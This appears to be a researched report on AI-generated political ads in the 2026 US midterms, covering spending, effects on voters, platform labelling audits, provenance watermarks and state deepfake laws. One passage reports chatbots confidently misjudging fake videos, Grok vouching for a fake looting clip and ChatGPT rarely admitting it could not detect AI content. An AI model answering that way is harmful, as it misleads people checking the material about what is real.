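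FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports a survey in which 20 percent of Republican consultants and 11 percent of Democratic consultants thought it ethical to make a whole ad with AI and not tell the public. That nine-point gap is far too small to explain a seven-to-one ratio in ads, though consultants may be more cautious in a survey than in a campaign. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Tuquero that Trump's use of AI imagery was a "normalizing force". A study by her organisation found that campaigns held back in 2024 because they feared how the press and the public would react.

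The counting method probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. Reporters and fact-checkers notice a deepfake of an opponent, but they may overlook a generated crowd behind a campaign's own candidate. If Democrats mostly used AI as Crockett's campaign seems to have done, the project would have missed more of their ads. The imbalance in attack deepfakes is a more reliable finding, because reporters and coders are most likely to catch those ads. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), noted that AI let Republicans show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton and Ocasio-Cortez. The ads against Cornyn and Massie used the same method on fellow Republicans.

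### One count behind several headlines

In October, news outlets published several different totals for AI-made political ads, most of them from the same list. The New York Times reported $137 million on 16 October, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, repeated the figure in Fortune five days later. Greenwood's article shows that the Wesleyan Media Project did the counting, and Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) also credits the project with finding the 220 ads. The $120 million in the Tech Times UK headline is the Republican share of that $137 million. Ten days before the Times article, the project's directors were still using the September figure in Franz and Ridout (2026), *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*.

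The source of the post-election figure is less certain. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, a short item for Nieman Lab, attributes it to Loreben Tuquero at Poynter, the journalism institute that owns PolitiFact, but does not mention who counted the ads. The figure is probably an update from the Wesleyan Media Project. Deck writes that the total was more than 3,000 times the amount in 2024, which fits the project's 2024 figure of less than $50,000. The pace is also plausible, since spending on the project's list rose by about $10 million a week between early September and mid-October, and reaching $187 million by 3 November would have taken about $18 million a week, in the period when campaigns advertise most.

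Deck also writes that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. That is more likely their share of the spending, which was already 88 percent in October. For their share of the ads to rise from 81 to 90 percent, sponsors would have had to add about 200 new ads, all Republican, in under three weeks. Almost any amount would look huge beside the 2024 figure of $50,000, and researchers probably missed a good deal of AI material that year too.

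### Did the ads sway voters?

In March 2026, political strategists and experts told Reuters that AI-generated political ads appeared to be effective. In September, Brumfiel (2026) wrote in NPR's *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* that it was unclear whether they would turn out voters. After the election, NPR gave a firm verdict in the headline of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The caption to the article's picture of Talarico celebrating calls him one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election.

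The summary printed with the article supports this verdict with two kinds of evidence. Republicans, who ran most of the AI ads, suffered "bruising" losses up and down the ballot, and Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning to use AI and had a lot left to try. These strategists may have seen private polling or tests of individual ads. But their business will want to sell AI ads in the next election, so "still learning" is a more convenient explanation for them than that voters disliked the ads. The radio version, *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026), predicts that AI companies will use data from this cycle to aim ads at very specific audiences, which doesn't help to establish what the 2026 ads did.

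Wins and losses are poor evidence of whether AI ads work. In the spring primaries, Paxton ran the dancing ad and beat Cornyn in the runoff on 26 May, and Massie lost to Gallrein a week earlier, after the "throuple" ads. Trump had endorsed both winners, which better explains their success, and Cornyn lost despite running AI ads of his own. The primary results alone would have suggested that AI ads worked very well, while the November results suggested the opposite.

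In November, the sponsors' party can't be separated from the year's political mood. Over 80 percent of the ads came from the Republican side, so in a bad year for Republicans most sponsors were going to lose, whatever their ads did. If a candidate lost six points to the national mood and gained one from a deepfake, he would still finish five points worse off, and the ad would look like a failure. He would also lose if the deepfake annoyed people and lowered his result by a point. The results alone don't show whether the ad helped or hurt.

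In Texas, any effect of the six online ads from June would be very difficult to detect. Advertisers spent over $112 million on the Senate race between 8 and 27 September, 82.5 percent of it from outside groups. Paxton himself spent almost nothing, apart from about $800,000 in coordination with his party. Voters had also heard for months about the allegations against him. In addition, candidates who are already behind may take more risks, so AI ads could appear more often in losing campaigns without causing any of the losses.

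Polls don't settle the matter either. In a survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95 percent of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. The NRSC's defence of the Talarico ad seems designed to answer this objection. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people. But voters often say they dislike negative ads, and campaigns keep paying for them in the belief that they work. FiftyPlusOne argues that a fake-looking ad may make people distrust the claim itself, so that a later, more credible ad making the same claim is less persuasive. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but nobody in this coverage has tested it on the 2026 ads.

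A good test would separate the effect of the message from the effect of the AI. A group with an ad like the NRSC's could randomly divide a list of households with streaming television into three. One would see the synthetic Talarico, another would see the same posts as plain text, and the third would see an unrelated ad. Researchers could then ask people in each group how they meant to vote, and check public records for whether they voted. The difference between the first two groups would be the effect of the deepfake, and the difference between the second and third would be the effect of the posts.

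The trial would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups, each evenly divided, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference between them, and more if some people miss part of the ad. Survey experiments are much cheaper and can detect larger, immediate changes in opinion, but they can't show how people vote weeks later.

Without a trial, researchers could compare neighbouring counties in different television markets, where one received an AI ad and the other didn't. For broadcast ads, they could start with the Wesleyan Media Project's list. For online ads, they would need to know who saw each video, and that information is scarce. Researchers at New York University who built an archive of AI political content wrote for Brookings, a Washington think tank, that they had lost access to large-scale data on what social media users see. The platforms' archives of political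 ads had gaps, and very few consultants sent in examples. The committees and companies that placed the 2026 ads are in the best position to run a proper trial because they choose who sees each ad, but they have little reason to publish results that their rivals could use.

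## How platforms label AI video, and what audits found

The sponsor of a political ad can disclose that AI made it, but most of the clips of food-stamp recipients and weeping pensioners were ordinary posts rather than ads. When someone reuploaded a clip without the maker's caption, viewers depended on the platform or other users to tell them it was synthetic. Meta, LinkedIn and Google all promised in 2024 to help people recognise such material, which first requires working out which uploads are synthetic.

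### Four signals a platform can use

The simplest signal is the uploader's own declaration. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, compared the rules of four platforms and found that TikTok, YouTube and Instagram require uploaders to declare realistic synthetic video, while X makes labeling optional. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* gives examples of what uploaders must declare, including a clip that makes it look as if hospital workers turned away sick patients, which is similar to the food-stamp videos. People who make open satire have little reason to avoid declaring it, but people who want a clip to pass as real have a strong reason. YouTube's penalties for repeatedly failing to declare include removing videos and ending payments, but they work only if YouTube notices.

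The tool that makes a video writes Content Credentials into the file, so they don't depend on the uploader's honesty. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' published rules, found that nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, say they look for embedded marks of this kind. Some tools, including Meta's, write a simpler note in a metadata field that states how a picture was made. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, defined the field.

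A hidden watermark such as Google's SynthID is part of the picture or sound. The tool alters pixels slightly, in a pattern that people can't see but a matching detector can recognise, so the mark stays with the video when somebody copies it. Heavy compression, filters or edits can still destroy it. Journalists at EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification site run by European public broadcasters, saw Google's detector miss a photograph of a screen showing an AI image. Each detector also recognises only certain marks. OpenAI adopted SynthID in 2026, but Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal.

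Detection software looks for statistical traces that generators leave in a video, so it doesn't need the toolmaker's help. It is the only one of these signals that could catch a clip made with a free model on someone's own computer if the person who made it declares nothing. It also makes mistakes. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, tested detectors on real and synthetic images from X and found that the detectors did steadily worse as generators improved.

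YouTube began using its own detection system in May 2026. YouTube explains in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) that uploaders who think the system is wrong can change the label, unless the file has Content Credentials showing that it is fully AI-generated or came from YouTube's own tools. This protects people whose real footage YouTube mislabels, but it also lets a dishonest uploader remove a correct label by answering "No", at least until a moderator reviews the video.

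### How Content Credentials work, and how they disappear

When a tool that supports the standard finishes a video, it writes a short record about the file, which includes statements such as the tool's name and that a generative model produced the content. It adds a hash of the video data, a short string of characters that changes if any of the data changes. The tool then signs the record with its company's secret key and attaches a certificate showing whose key it is.

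To check the file, software recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the record, and tests the signature. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the company issued this record for exactly this video. An editing program can add its own signed entry, so the record can include a history of edits. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that the record on a Sora clip included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".

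Nobody can alter this data without breaking the signature, but anyone can delete it, so the Post is only half right to call it tamperproof. Once the data is deleted, the file looks like any of the billions of ordinary videos that never had it. The signature also covers only where a file came from and, as LeeYouk (2026) points out in *Unspectacular Feed*, doesn't establish that what the video shows is accurate.

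Deleting the record takes no skill, and people often do it by accident. A platform converts each upload into several sizes and qualities, and every version is a new file whose data no longer match the old hash. To preserve the history, the platform would have to read the original record and write and sign a new one. Screen recording loses the record in the same way. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped the data, as did cropping it. Some files never had a record. According to The Post, the version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible watermark nor Content Credentials.

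### One clip, from the generator to a news article

If someone used Google's Gemini to make a new version of the Atlanta interview, in which a synthetic woman says she sells her food stamps, the video would carry a visible watermark, Content Credentials and SynthID. This is close to the best case for labelling. When Rijsbosch and colleagues checked files from Luma, the only label was a visible watermark, which cropping would remove.

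The maker posts the clip on TikTok without declaring that it is AI-generated, so the first signal fails. TikTok reads the Content Credentials and adds a label anyway, as it did with a Gemini video in the researchers' test. A second user then plays the clip on a phone, records the screen, and crops out the watermark and TikTok's label. The recording has no Content Credentials, but SynthID has probably survived if the recording is good.

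The second user posts the copy on X, which doesn't require a declaration and doesn't say how it detects AI. Whether the copy gets a label depends on whether X checks for SynthID. In the researchers' test, X labelled files from its own tool, Grok. It also labelled files from Gemini, OpenAI and Runway, which all had both SynthID and Content Credentials, but missed files from Adobe and CapCut that had Content Credentials but no SynthID. This could mean that X checks for SynthID, or that it accepts Content Credentials only from certain companies. The researchers didn't upload any screen recordings, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

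An influencer then cuts ten seconds of the copy into a long video of herself talking. Because most of her video is real, the AI clip is harder to detect with software that scores the whole file. Rijsbosch and colleagues found deepfake segments inside longer compilations of this kind. When a partisan site quotes "a woman in Atlanta" in an article, no platform label can appear beside the quote.

The site's reporter could still check the video, since anyone can now upload one to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI made it. Gemini will look for the SynthID watermark. In October 2025, the public could not check Sora clips this way because OpenAI kept its detector for internal use. In September 2026, OpenAI's public tool still accepted only images and audio. A negative result is weak evidence that a clip is real, because another company's model may have made it.

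Asking a chatbot whether a video is AI-generated is much less reliable. Grok had already claimed that a fake looting video showed two real Walmart stores in Louisiana. In tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92 percent of fake Sora videos, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. Only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers disclosed that it couldn't detect AI content, compared with 10 percent for Gemini and 13 percent for Grok.

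### What the audits found

In October 2025, The Post uploaded its Sora clip to eight platforms with default settings. Only YouTube showed a notice, "Altered or synthetic content," which viewers had to click into the description to see. All eight platforms removed the Content Credentials. The test used only one clip, so it can't measure how often platforms label AI video, but it did show that the system the companies had advertised wasn't working from end to end.

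The same month, Indicator published a larger test, in which its reporters posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 percent. TikTok labelled only content made with its own tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. The companies that replied did not dispute the results.

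Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. It reported that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains why the same file could get a label on one site and none on another. Google and OpenAI used different versions of Content Credentials, while Meta used the IPTC's metadata field. Instagram seemed to read only the IPTC field and LinkedIn only Content Credentials. Pinterest read both, but could handle OpenAI's version and not Google's more complex one. The companies could fix all of this by agreeing on which metadata to write and read.

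Rijsbosch and colleagues ran the most recent test, on 21 September 2026. They used each of ten popular tools to make an image and a video of a person walking down a street, or just one of the two if the tool didn't allow both. They uploaded all 17 files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and only the eight videos to YouTube. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61 percent. Instagram and TikTok had each labelled six of the eight videos, YouTube five and X three. The video made with Gemini was the only one that all four platforms labelled.

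| Platform | One Sora clip, October 2025 (The Washington Post) | Images and videos, March 2026 (Indicator) | Images and videos, September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Notice in description | About half | 5 of 8 (videos only) |
| TikTok | No notice | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | No notice | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | No notice | 67% | Not tested |
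| Pinterest | No notice | 67% | Not tested |
| X | No notice | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| Facebook | No notice | Not tested | Not tested |

The increase in Instagram's labelling is too large to be chance, even though the two tests used different mixtures of tools. In September, Instagram labelled every file from OpenAI and Google. Either it had started to read Content Credentials, or those two companies had started to fill in the simpler field as well.

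In all these tests, researchers uploaded fresh files without trying to hide anything. Posts that people find in their feeds are a harder test. *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Kuipers, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined 12,315 short videos. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that 52 percent of its YouTube Shorts with AI hashtags also had a platform label, compared with 38 percent of its TikTok videos with such hashtags. The platforms could have found many of the unlabelled videos by reading the captions, where the makers had disclosed their use of AI.

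To study existing posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and for words about AI itself. They collected 10,722 posts, and three of them examined a random 500. Among the 400 found through the political and crisis words, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14, or 33 percent, had a platform label. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to almost a half. The researchers could also count only the fakes they recognised, and five posts in which they found no clear sign of AI had a platform label. Across both sets of search words, the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

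These researchers followed European Commission guidelines from July 2026, which define deepfakes to include realistic pictures of people or events that could plausibly exist, as well as fakes of real people, so the invented woman in Atlanta would count.

Even when a label exists, viewers may not see it. In the same data, 60 percent of Instagram's labels and 82 percent of YouTube's were directly visible, and the rest were in the description. All the labels on TikTok and X were visible. Other researchers have run experiments to test whether viewers pay attention to labels.

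New laws also require AI companies to give the public a way to check whether a file is AI-generated. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Midjourney and TikTok, for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* (August 2026). Seven appeared to have no public detector. In 243 tests of the other six companies' tools, only one tool identified every image made by its own company's generator. Cropping is a known weakness. EBU Spotlight cites a July Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector failed to recognise some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview.

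### X and Facebook

Indicator's two label audits left out X and Facebook, where much political video circulates. The September upload test did include X, which labelled the smallest share of uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected posts using political and crisis words, and found AI labels on only 1 percent of those from X, compared with 19 percent on Instagram and 11 percent on TikTok. Some of that difference may come from people posting less AI material on X, so the upload test is better evidence of weak labelling.

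X introduced a penalty for undisclosed AI video in March 2026, after the war with Iran began. As 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage* (2026) reports, creators in X's revenue-sharing scheme who post AI videos of armed conflict without saying so lose their payments for 90 days, or permanently if they do it again. The rule applies only to creators in the scheme, as Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) notes, and only to videos of armed conflict, so a creator can still earn money from a fake clip of a welfare recipient.

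The evidence on Facebook consists of The Post's single clip and a few cases. The best-documented case comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions. On 15 June 2025, during a war between Israel and Iran, a page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI video of ruined buildings in the Israeli city of Haifa. The video had more than 700,000 views, according to the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*. Six users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it and no fact-checker rated it, although the news agency AFP had already debunked a very similar video from TikTok. Meta told the Board that the post needed no label, but the Board said that Meta should have applied its strongest AI label. Meta investigated the accounts behind the page only after the Board asked questions, then disabled three of them and removed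 the page.

The Board also found that a video on Meta's platforms got an AI label only if the uploader disclosed the use of AI or staff escalated the case to a specialist team. It called this approach neither robust nor comprehensive enough.

The Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* describes another Facebook case, in which hundreds of users reported an eight-second video of Péter Magyar, then a Hungarian opposition leader, that appeared to be AI-generated. Meta again decided that the video needed no label. The Board accepted the case but never ruled on it, because the user deleted the post. Magyar was prime minister by the time the Board recorded this in May 2026.

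Instagram's automatic labels in September show that Meta has since changed something. It may have made the same change on Facebook, but none of these audits has tested that. The Facebook cases also can't show how often Facebook labels AI video, because the Board picks cases in which something may have gone wrong.

### What the platforms say

Google told The Post that Content Credentials would take time to adopt and that its work was continuing. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read the data for internal use but don't show it to users. Rijsbosch and colleagues criticize the platforms but acknowledge that reliable detection becomes very difficult once someone has stripped a file's marks, and that there is no official guidance on how to handle mistaken labels.

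A study of labels also does not count the posts that platforms remove. The EU requires platforms to log their moderation decisions in a public database. Between January 2025 and September 2026, about 9 percent of Instagram's entries in the database concerned synthetic media, and in nearly all of those cases Instagram had removed the post or shown it to fewer people.

TikTok has published the largest count of AI labels. By July 2026 it had labelled over 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated, according to C2PA (2026), the group behind Content Credentials. That count doesn't show what share of AI videos TikTok's system catches, because the share also depends on how many went unlabelled. Three billion labels would cover three-quarters of AI uploads if there had been 4 billion, but only a quarter if there had been 12 billion.

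The figure is also a poor guide to TikTok as a whole. Users upload more than 100 million items a day, according to Fast Forward's *TikTok Lets You Filter Out Its Billion AI Videos*, or about 3 billion a month, while TikTok's labeled total has built up over a much longer period. That total also includes labels that creators added themselves, which made up 37 percent of TikTok's labels in the data that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected.

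### User notes in place of fact-checkers

An AI label doesn't indicate whether a video's claims are true. Meta has paid professional fact-checkers to assess claims on Facebook and Instagram, and it added their verdicts to posts and showed those posts to fewer people. In January 2025 it announced that it would end this programme in the United States and copy Community Notes, the system X has run since 2021. Meta still uses fact-checkers elsewhere, but in September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries.

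On both companies' platforms, volunteers write short notes with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate them. Software publishes a note only if enough raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. This makes it hard for one political side to publish a note alone, but a good note can stay hidden if too few people rate it or if raters split along party lines.

According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a note doesn't reduce a post's reach. Ads aren't eligible for notes, so nobody could attach one to a paid video like those Citizens for Sanity ran against Talarico. Politicians' ordinary posts are eligible, even though Facebook exempted them from fact-checking in 2019. Meta can also copy a note onto near-identical posts in the same app if raters agree, which could help label reuploads.

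Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* found notes on 3.0 percent of the Instagram posts and 20.5 percent of the X posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025. Meta replied that notes now appear on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks did, and that its programme is younger than X's. Indicator's finding and Meta's count can both be true if volunteers choose different claims from the ones professionals would.

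The best figures on how quickly X's volunteers respond to AI video come from Chrysidis and colleagues, who studied notes on misleading posts up to January 2026, including about 86,000 on posts with video. AI-generated clips made up 12.8 percent of these videos, while 75.6 percent were genuine footage with a misleading caption, which no AI label would catch. The AI clips' share was about a quarter higher among the most popular posts.

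The median wait for someone to write a first note was 11.3 hours for AI clips, about two hours longer than for miscaptioned footage. Viewers waited longer still, because a note needs ratings before it is published. Raters reached a verdict on at least one note for 36 percent of the AI clips, compared with about 30 percent of other misleading videos, probably because a garbled sign or a Sora watermark is easier to accept than an argument about context. At least 64 percent of the AI clips had notes written but none published.

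Attention to a post fades quickly, and notes have historically appeared after roughly 80 percent of a post's engagement had already happened, according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). A note can discourage later sharing, but by then most of the clip's audience has already seen it.

In September 2025, X began letting AI systems write notes to try to speed up the process. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe X's own AI writer, which produced 52 percent of the notes that the public saw in June 2026. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60 percent of the time. The number of published notes rose by 86 percent in about a year. The writer uses versions of Grok, the chatbot that got the looting video wrong, but other models check its drafts against the sources, and human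 volunteers still decide which notes appear. X's paper gives no separate times for AI video, so it is unclear whether the 11-hour wait has shrunk.

### Who has a legal duty to label

In the EU, most labeling duties fall on the companies that make AI tools and the people who use them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to put machine-readable marks on their systems' output. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must visibly disclose it, but the law exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, an exemption that covers many of the people who post such clips. EBU Spotlight overstated the law when it wrote that the EU now requires labels on all AI-generated content.

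Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires large platforms to reduce serious risks to elections and public debate. It lists prominent labels on realistic fakes as one way to do so, but it doesn't require labels or set a share of fakes that platforms must catch.

Since 2 August, California's AI Transparency Act has required AI companies with more than a million monthly users to embed hidden marks in their output, offer users a visible mark, and provide a public detection tool. An amendment that Newsom signed in October 2025 will also require large platforms to show users any information in a file about whether AI made or altered it, starting on 1 January 2027, two months after the midterms.

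Under Indian rules that took effect in February 2026, large social media companies must ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and label material they confirm is synthetic. China has required platforms to review and label AI content since September 2025, according to Mantzarlis. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer AI services to label their output, including realistic deepfakes, but doesn't require platforms to label clips that users upload. The South Korean government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines.

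## State laws on AI in political ads

The European and Californian labelling rules apply mainly to the companies that make AI tools and run platforms. American states' election laws mostly regulate the people who make, pay for or share AI-generated material instead. Oregon passed such a law in 2024, and it had its first real test in 2026.

### Jonathan Lockwood's videos in Oregon

Jonathan Lockwood, a former legislative aide, ran in the May 2026 Republican primary for Oregon's 5th Congressional District, hoping to unseat the Democrat Janelle Bynum. VanderHart (2026), in *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law*, describes AI videos on Lockwood's campaign Facebook page that he didn't label as AI. In one, Bynum, who used to run several McDonald's restaurants, wears an exaggerated version of the uniform, hands a drag queen the keys to a girls' locker room and says "Don't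 let me down." In another, Bynum has claws, Governor Tina Kotek's eyes glow red, and the two menace terrified children beside a statue of a winged goat. That video had more than 300,000 views by July.

Mary Doyle, a Democratic candidate in a different district, complained to the state on 15 May, four days before the primary. Lockwood lost to Patti Adair, who won 60 percent of the vote. The Secretary of State's office opened an investigation in July, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026). If the office concludes that Lockwood broke the law, it can take him to court, where a judge could fine him up to $10,000. It is not clear whether the office has reached a decision.

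Which political ads a state law covers depends on how it defines "synthetic media". Oregon's *SB 1571* (2024) requires campaign communications that contain synthetic media to disclose the manipulation. The material must be realistic but false, show events that did not happen, and lead a reasonable person to believe that it shows a real individual. It must also give a reasonable person a materially different impression from "the unaltered, original version". The law exempts satire and parody.

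Lockwood has a good case under the first test, since nobody is likely to believe that the governor has glowing red eyes. He also told election officials that the law excludes satire, and he calls the complaint an attempt to censor him. Another clip he posted, of black-clad rioters swarming Trump supporters in Portland, is easier to believe. But the law could be hardest to apply to that clip, because invented rioters may not count as "a real individual".

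The second test could cause problems in more serious cases, because a video generated from a typed prompt has no original version. A defendant could argue from the wording that the law covers only altered recordings. A court might well reject that reading, because it would exempt most of the deepfakes that worried legislators.

### A decision in Colorado, and complaints elsewhere

A similar case in Colorado has led to a decision. In June 2026 the Independence Institute, a right-leaning think tank, posted a video with an AI-generated likeness of Cathy Kipp, a Democratic state senator, working as a supermarket cashier. She refuses to give a customer change because the money should go to education. Kipp had sponsored the legislation behind a ballot measure that would let the state keep more tax revenue, mostly for schools. In August she filed the first complaint under Colorado's 2024 disclosure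 law, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state’s deepfake disclosure law*.

The video did have a disclaimer, "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" The state's Elections Division said this was not the clear and conspicuous notice the law requires. Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026) reports that the hearing officer, Macon Cowles, agreed because the text was too small and stayed on screen for about three seconds. He dismissed the complaint anyway, because the law exempts satire and parody without defining either. The division had argued that the video was political advocacy and didn't parody anything Kipp had said or done. Kipp cannot refile the complaint.

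The Colorado dismissal doesn't bind anyone in Oregon, but Lockwood's videos are more absurd than the cashier video and rely on a similar exemption. If Oregon's officials reason as Cowles did, Lockwood will win. The Colorado case also took too long to affect the campaign, since voters approved the ballot measure on 3 November and news of the dismissal came three weeks later.

Realistic images without an obvious joke are harder to defend. In October a committee called Don't Rank Julia, which opposed Julia Brim-Edwards's campaign to chair Oregon's Multnomah County, posted a picture of her looking older, greyer and grimmer than in the television interview it resembled. OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026) reports that the file's metadata contained the phrase "made with Google AI". A donor to the committee said its designer had used Photoshop,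 not AI. Oregon's law may still apply, because it also covers "similar digital technology". The state would still have to show that her grimmer expression gives voters a materially different impression of her.

Oregon's law also applies to fakes that flatter a candidate. The Source's *Deschutes County candidate accused of illegal AI fake out on campaign website* describes a complaint against Brooke West, a county commission candidate, over images that VanderHart says showed West herself.

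Similar complaints arose in other states that autumn. Democrats wanted a group to withdraw a mailer showing a state Senate candidate burning somebody's trousers (Santos, 2026, *Republican-backed PAC accused of violating Washington AI ad law*). In Wisconsin, a resident filed a complaint about an image of the Democrat Rebecca Cooke in an ad by the Republican congressman Derrick Van Orden (Focal News, 2026, *Wisconsin ethics panel receives complaint over AI image*). Cooke's campaign had already sent Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter, one of the legal threats Walker (2026) covered for Axios in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*.

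### Texas and the 30-day window

Texas has one of the strictest laws, passed in 2019. Dale writes in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* that a person breaks this law by making a deepfake video and getting it published or distributed in the 30 days before an election. Prosecutors have to prove that the maker intended both to deceive and to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The penalty is up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $4,000, or both, according to the Wyoming Legislature's *Survey of deepfake and synthetic media legislation* (2024).

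The National Republican Senatorial Committee released its long deepfake of James Talarico on 11 March, 237 days before the general election. The law's 30-day window for that election opened on 4 October, so the law didn't cover the ad when it came out, regardless of the committee's intent.

Even in October, a prosecutor might have struggled to prove intent to deceive. The ad showed an "AI GENERATED" notice for nearly its whole length, and a narrator called it a "dramatic reading". Hany Farid, the forensics specialist, told Dale that he missed the notice the first time he watched. The committee could have used larger type, but its use of small type is weak evidence of a crime.

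A ban that applies only in the month before an election restricts less speech than a year-round ban, so it is easier to defend in court. It also covers the weeks when a victim has the least time to respond. But campaigns can still use AI-generated ads during the other eleven months to give voters a lasting impression of an opponent. It is also unclear whether someone who posts an ad in June and leaves it online in October has distributed it within the restricted period.

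### Disclaimers, bans and the number of states

Most state laws on AI in political ads require a disclaimer, but the details vary widely, as summaries in the Montana Legislature's *Regulating AI Elections Examples Memo Attachments* show. Florida requires a disclaimer on certain political ads made with generative AI and intended to injure or deceive. Indiana's law covers fabricated media that a reasonable person couldn't recognise as altered. New Mexico can bring criminal charges against people who distribute deceptive media without a disclaimer. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata, which could help investigators but not ordinary viewers.

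A smaller group of states bans deceptive deepfakes, at least near an election. The table compares three of these bans with Oregon's disclaimer law and a California law that a judge has since struck down.

| State | Rule | Period | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Ban on deepfake videos made to deceive and to hurt a candidate or influence the result | 30 days before an election | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine |
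| Minnesota | Ban on knowingly sharing a deepfake to hurt a candidate or influence the election | 90 days before an election or primary convention | Criminal charges |
| Maryland | Ban on realistic impersonation intended to deceive voters | All year | Action by the state only |
| Oregon | Disclaimer on realistic fakes in campaign communications | No period stated in the act | Civil penalty of up to $10,000 |
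| California (AB 2839) | Ban on deceptive election content, with exceptions for labelled parody and candidates' labelled fakes of themselves | 120 days before an election to 60 days after | Lawsuits by anyone who received the material |

Published counts of states with these laws range from 26 to more than 30. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) lists 26 states that enacted bans or disclosure rules between 2019 and 2025. FiftyPlusOne reported at least 29 in June 2026, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures. The counts differ partly because legislatures kept passing laws.

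Counts also differ because they include different laws. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley Rein, counts more than 30 states, also in June. Its total includes states where people can sue over the use of their face or voice under general "right of publicity" laws, which need not mention elections. A count of enacted laws can also include laws no longer in force. Gueorguieva and her colleagues discuss California's AB 2839 among the state laws, although a judge blocked it within weeks of its signing.

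### Kohls v. Bonta

In 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", made a parody in which an imitation of Kamala Harris calls herself the "ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded by backing two laws, which he signed on 17 September 2024. AB 2655 required large platforms to deal with deceptive election content, and AB 2839 applied to the people who post it. Kohls sued the same day, and the satirical site The Babylon Bee, X and others later brought their own challenges.

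Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 two weeks later. In his US District Court ruling, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), he summarized California's argument that the law restricted only knowing falsehoods that cause real harm. The state compared it with established rules against defamation and fraud, and pointed out that it covered only material that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. Satirists could still publish if they added a label.

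In the US District Court's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), his final ruling on AB 2839, Mendez rejected these arguments. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But the law singled out speech by topic, and it punished only fakes likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, so a fake that made a candidate look good was legal. It also treated candidates and broadcasters more leniently than ordinary users. A law that discriminates in these ways must be the least restrictive means of achieving its purpose, and Mendez found that this one was not.

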